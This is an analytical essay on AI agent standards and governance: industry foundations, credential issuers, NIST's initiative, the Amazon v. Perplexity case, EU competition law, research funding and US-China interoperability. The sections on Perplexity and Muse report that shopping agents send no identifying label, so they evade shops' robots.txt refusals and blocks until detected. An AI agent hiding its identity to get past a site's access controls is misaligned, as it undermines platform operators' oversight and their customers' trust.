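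Industry foundations usually move faster than formal standards bodies. Within nine months of its launch, the Agentic AI Foundation had a board, had overseen a major new version of MCP and had taken in A2A. By May it had 190 member organisations, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026). The IETF's Web Bot Auth, by contrast, is still a draft. The foundation had a head start because MCP and A2A already existed when they joined it, but engineers who maintain running software can also change a specification without waiting for a formal international ballot. Fast changes make more work for users, who had to adapt when MCP broke compatibility with its earlier versions.

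Critics can reasonably object that the members who pay most will dominate. The Agentic AI Foundation tells prospective members that it is early enough for them to "shape the agenda, not just join it". A sensor supplier with ten employees could join for $10,000 but wouldn't get a guaranteed seat. At $1.30 to the pound, the fee is about £7,700, or the profit on 77 orders if each earns £100.

Defenders can reply that the foundation's community resources and events are open to everyone, and that its government agencies and universities don't all share the interests of large software companies. If sponsors abuse their position, developers can also fork an open specification, meaning they copy it and continue it separately. The threat of a fork works well for a software library, because one user can switch without asking anyone else, but less well for a protocol, because a firm that leaves on its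 own loses the whole network.

The objection is therefore strongest for the budget and the choice of projects, which the board influences directly. Publishing how each member voted on those matters would take almost no effort. Giving small users a few elected seats would reduce the largest members' influence somewhat, so those members are unlikely to offer the seats voluntarily.

### Issuers, directories and test suites

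The laboratory can decide for itself which credential issuers to accept, but it isn't going to investigate 50 of them to buy £400 worth of sensors, so its agent will probably use a list that came with the software. Whoever writes that list will have something like the power that browser makers have over web certificates. An agent vendor that also sells credentials could leave out a cheaper competitor, or admit every issuer that pays a fee and repeat the DigiNotar disaster. Published criteria, written reasons for a refusal and an appeal to somebody outside the company would limit both abuses. They would also delay removing an issuer that criminals had already broken into, so the list's owner should be able to suspend an issuer before the appeal.

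Directories have a similar problem. Suppose a directory brings a supplier 20 orders a week, each with £100 in profit, and its operator removes the supplier by mistake. If an appeal takes three weeks, the supplier loses £6,000. But keeping every accused supplier listed for three weeks would be worse for buyers whenever the accusation was true. The operator could instead keep the entry, add a warning and advise buyers to pay only through escrow until it had decided the case.

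No single body certifies agents. MCP's shared test suite comes closest, but it covers only one protocol. Each final change to the specification must have a matching test, which gives the people who write the tests some power, because a test effectively settles what ambiguous wording means. For instance, if a test for a shopping protocol accepted only prices without tax, suppliers whose prices included tax would have to change their software, even if the specification allowed both. Anyone proposing such a test should therefore have to publish it for comment, as with a change to the specification.

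Tests of this kind can show that a supplier's agent formats a quote correctly, but not that it keeps its promises or resists attack. A buyer would need an auditor to check those claims, and an auditor who depends on fees from the companies it certifies has a reason to be lenient, as TRUSTe's record suggests. Having a registry assign auditors at random would weaken that incentive, but companies could no longer choose a cheaper auditor.

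### NIST's agent standards initiative

In the United States, the government has chosen to help companies to write standards, not to write them itself. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. NIST divides the work into three pillars:

1. It will support agent standards led by industry, and American leadership in international standards bodies.
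2. It will foster open-source protocols that communities develop and maintain.
3. It will advance research on the security and identity of agents.

The third pillar began with two requests for public comment. The centre asked for information on agent security, with replies due on 9 March. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory published a concept paper on the identity and authorisation of agents, with comments due on 2 April. Identity and authorisation matter in the sensor purchase because the supplier has to establish whom an agent acts for and what it may promise. The centre planned to hold sessions from April on barriers to adoption in particular sectors, and NIST said that research, guidelines and other deliverables would follow.

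Guidance on identity could reduce the number of incompatible credentials, particularly if federal agencies then bought only products that followed it. But the launch plan leaves open who approves credential issuers and whether a shop must deal with an agent that has an acceptable credential. American courts have begun to address the second question.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, with an optional agent that can shop for the user. The agent takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on what to do next. The browser on the user's own computer then contacts Amazon.

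Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not permit this. The dispute centred on the user-agent string, a label that software sends to a website to identify itself. Perplexity chose not to send one that revealed when the agent was active. Such a label would have let Amazon recognise and block the agent.

In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. A 2016 ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, favored Amazon's position. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that under this ruling a platform may withdraw a third party's access even if users have willingly shared their passwords. In March 2026 a district judge who had called the dispute close ordered Perplexity to keep its agent off Amazon while the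 case continued.

The Ninth Circuit overturned that order on 4 August in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). The law punishes anyone who "accesses" a computer without authorisation, and the judges concluded that the user was accessing Amazon, using the agent as a tool. Perplexity's servers received pictures and sent instructions, but they never contacted Amazon's servers directly. The 2016 decision didn't settle the question, because the court had assumed access without discussing it. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary shoppers criminals for helping Perplexity access Amazon.

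Amazon's evidence of harm did not persuade the court either. Only one of the security risks that Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon. The court called the evidence limited and thought that a ban would reduce consumer choice.

The ruling is narrow, though. The judges said they were not creating a new legal regime for agents, and that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. The National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* suggests that a future case could turn out differently if a company's own servers contacted the website, or if its agent acted without a specific instruction from the user.

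The appeals court left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). At a hearing on 20 November the district judge indicated that a claim about the actions of Perplexity's own employees might be viable (Eslinger, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, 2026). On 1 December the judge dismissed part of the amended case but allowed claims about the agent on iPhones and iPads to continue, though Amazon still has to prove them (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

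For now, an American platform can forbid other companies' agents in its terms and try to block them technically, but it probably can't rely on anti-hacking law to stop an agent that runs in the customer's own browser.

### Why an honest agent may be the first one out

On 20 September Amazon also blocked Muse, Meta's new assistant. Shoppers who used it saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026) points out that those conditions bind the shopper, not Meta. If Amazon went to court to enforce them, the most obvious defendant would be the shopper.

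Muse controls an ordinary browser and has no user-agent string of its own, so its visits look like the customer's. Amazon uses its robots.txt file, which lists what automated visitors may read, to ask 99 named agents, including Google's shopping agent, to stay away from the whole site. An agent that doesn't identify itself can avoid this refusal and keep shopping until Amazon detects it.

P3P penalised honest websites, and Web Bot Auth could penalise honest agents in the same way, because a signature would make an agent easier to recognise and turn away. Suppose an agent earns its maker £1 an order and places 1,000 orders a day at one shop. If the shop rejects every agent that identifies itself, the maker loses £1,000 a day by being honest. Few makers will adopt an identity standard on those terms, so identification needs to come with some right of access. For example, a shop could let an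 agent with a valid signature and the customer's permission do whatever the customer could do by hand, up to a reasonable number of requests per minute.

Amazon has real security concerns. It says Muse appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta says Muse can't see passwords or payment methods, because it keeps them in secure storage. An independent test could resolve that disagreement. But Amazon also complained that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages, which is a commercial objection. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* quotes a statement in which Perplexity argues that Amazon wants to keep customers looking at advertisements. Amazon also launched its own agent products in 2025.

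A security check can be justified and still serve to exclude rivals. Suppose fraud through outside agents costs a shop 40p an order, and the shop loses another £3 an order in advertising income because agents ignore adverts. If customers would otherwise buy by hand, banning agents saves the shop £3.40 an order, only 12% of it from preventing fraud. Even after the agent's maker stops the fraud, the shop still gains £3 an order from the ban, so it has an incentive to find another objection. A regulator could therefore ask the shop to say in advance what would satisfy it, and then check whether it lifts the ban once those conditions are met.

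The cost of passing a check can also exclude rivals. If a shop requires a £50,000 audit, the audit costs 5p an order for an agent that places a million orders a year and £50 an order for one that places 1,000. A shop that exempted its own agent would have an advantage even if the audit were excellent. Shops that require an audit should have to apply the same test to their own agents, accept audits done for other shops, and let small agents operate under low spending limits until they can afford one.

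### What European law could require

European competition law can require a powerful company to do business with a rival. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids the abuse of a dominant position. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on Android Auto, Google's system for car screens, after Google refused to make it work with an app for finding charging points. The court held that such a refusal can be an abuse if the dominant company built its platform for others to use too, even if the app could survive without access to it. A company may still refuse if access would endanger the platform's security.

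The maker of a shopping agent would have to show that the shop was dominant and that its owner had opened the platform to outsiders in a relevant way. A marketplace open to sellers is not obviously open to buyers' software. The security exception would then raise the arguments about Muse again, and a court would judge the evidence.

The Digital Markets Act applies to very large platforms that the European Commission has designated as gatekeepers, including Amazon's marketplace. It requires them to give users, and third parties that users authorise, free and continuous access to the users' data. A laboratory's agent could probably use this right to read the laboratory's past orders, but European law gives it no clear right to place new ones. The Act's broad interoperability duty for hardware and software features covers operating systems and virtual assistants, not shops. European law is still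 more useful to an agent's maker than American anti-hacking law.

### What public funders can do about duplication

ARIA promises to avoid repeating existing work by reusing infrastructure and tools, and says it will "happily give grants to existing projects" to extend them. Its request that arena competitors open their work afterwards, with exceptions for safety, also helps avoid duplication.

Open code makes reuse possible, but two teams can still publish open-source software with incompatible formats. ARIA also wants some duplication. It plans to fund several kinds of agent, from simple ones restricted to a list of known protocols to ones that invent their own, and to use the arena to find out which works best. That justifies funding three negotiation methods, but it is a poor reason to fund three formats for recording a spending limit.

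Schmidt Sciences' parallel funding call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, instead pays for testing and strengthening existing infrastructure, including support for features such as identity, reputation and commitments. The call's rationale is that protocols such as A2A tend to put usefulness before security, and that network effects make them hard to replace.

Repairing an existing protocol is probably the faster way to protect its current users. But if every funder did only that, no alternative would be ready when a test revealed a fault that those users couldn't repair. Repairing old protocols and building new tools complement each other as long as ARIA's tools can work with existing protocols.

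The funders overlap more in testing. ARIA is paying for an arena, and Schmidt Sciences particularly emphasizes realistic testbeds. Schmidt Sciences also invites proposals for infrastructure that lets testbeds work together and for ways to log what many agents do. If both funders required the same basic log, researchers could compare failures across testbeds.

Maintaining shared tools is harder to fund than inventing them. A company can sell a good negotiating agent, but a public test suite or registry may end up without direct funding, as UDDI's directory did. ARIA wants industry partners to continue its work after the programme ends, and plans to provide engineers to help organisations adopt the tools. Maintenance need not be expensive. If a test suite cost £60,000 a year, the Agentic AI Foundation's 190 members could cover it with about £316 each.

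### Five instruments and their costs

Funders, foundations and public buyers can all discourage unnecessary standards without banning anything.

| Instrument | What it does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Conformance test | Shows whether two programs follow a standard in the same way | Someone has to update it for every version |
| Profile | Fixes the options in an existing standard for one kind of use | Less flexibility, and too many profiles cause new fragmentation |
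| Merger or expiry date | Ends a duplicate standard or a gateway on an agreed day | Users of the losing standard have to move |
| Funding condition | Makes applicants reuse existing work or explain why they can't | Paperwork, and a risk of rejecting a better design |
| Procurement rule | Gives suppliers a large customer that insists on a standard | Fewer bidders, and a large mistake if the buyer picks badly |

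Writing a profile of an existing protocol is often the easiest way to start. A2A supports signed agent cards but doesn't enforce them, so a group of laboratories could publish a short profile that makes signatures compulsory, names the accepted issuers and changes nothing else. Suppliers would not need a new protocol. But if hospitals, universities and local councils each wrote a slightly different profile, suppliers would soon have to support several formats again.

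A merger date helps when each firm is waiting for the others. In the ten-firm example, the first B-firm to move lost out until the others followed. If all four switch on the same day, none of them bears that loss. They still have to pay for new software, but a firm on the larger standard could offer to share that cost because it gains 4 points from the merger.

Funders can require applicants to compare their plans with existing tools at modest cost. Suppose each applicant for a £500,000 grant spends 40 hours on the comparison at £30 an hour, which costs £1,200. If the comparison stops even one grant in 100 from paying for something that already exists, it saves an average of £5,000 per grant. A funder should still accept "the existing tool is insecure" as a reason to build a new one, provided the applicant shows how it is insecure.

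Procurement rules need to test whether a standard is used in practice, which the American order to buy OSI computers did not do. A rule for agents could let the buyer withhold part of the payment until the supplier's agent has completed a purchase with an independent company's agent. Suppliers may raise their bids in response. Even a 2% increase on a £1m contract would cost the buyer £20,000, so the rule makes most sense for standards that many later buyers will also use.

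### American and Chinese systems

In the 2026 Singapore Consensus, American and Chinese researchers agree on what agents need. Its steering committee includes people from Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Lab and the University of California, Berkeley, and its contributors include staff of Alibaba, Huawei, OpenAI and Anthropic. Bengio and colleagues call for ways to identify agents. Their companion report on managing the risks of agents sets out ten principles, including traceable identity, auditability and human oversight, and describes the governance context in the United States, China, Singapore and the EU.

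The main document describes itself as a scientific consensus and "not a policy document", so it doesn't choose protocols or issuers. Two countries could therefore follow the same principle in incompatible ways. One might trace every agent through a government register and the other through certificates from private companies. Agents in both countries would be traceable, but an agent from one might not be able to verify an agent from the other. The companion report finds that shared safety standards are easier to achieve for some principles than for others, and that multi-agent systems remain an area of research.

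Governments have reasons to keep their systems apart. NIST presents its initiative partly as a way of "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier", which gives Chinese officials little reason to regard the resulting standards as neutral. China's developers already have ANP. The founding contributors to the Agentic AI Foundation are all American companies, and a Chinese company could not buy the same guaranteed seat as a Platinum member because none are for sale.

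If a maker in Shenzhen offers the sensors for £320, but the laboratory's agent can't verify the seller, the laboratory either pays £400 at home or uses an importer that takes part of the £80 difference. The two countries could avoid this without sharing a whole system if each recognised the other's signed statements on a short list of facts, such as whether a company exists, whether a key belongs to it and whether that key has been revoked.

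Mutual recognition would require some trust in a foreign issuer, whose government might order it to sign a false credential. Public logs like those for web certificates would expose the forgery, though probably not before an attacker had used it. The laboratory could accept that risk for a £320 order with the money in escrow. For medical equipment or advanced computer chips, it would want stronger evidence, and governments might insist on their own checks.
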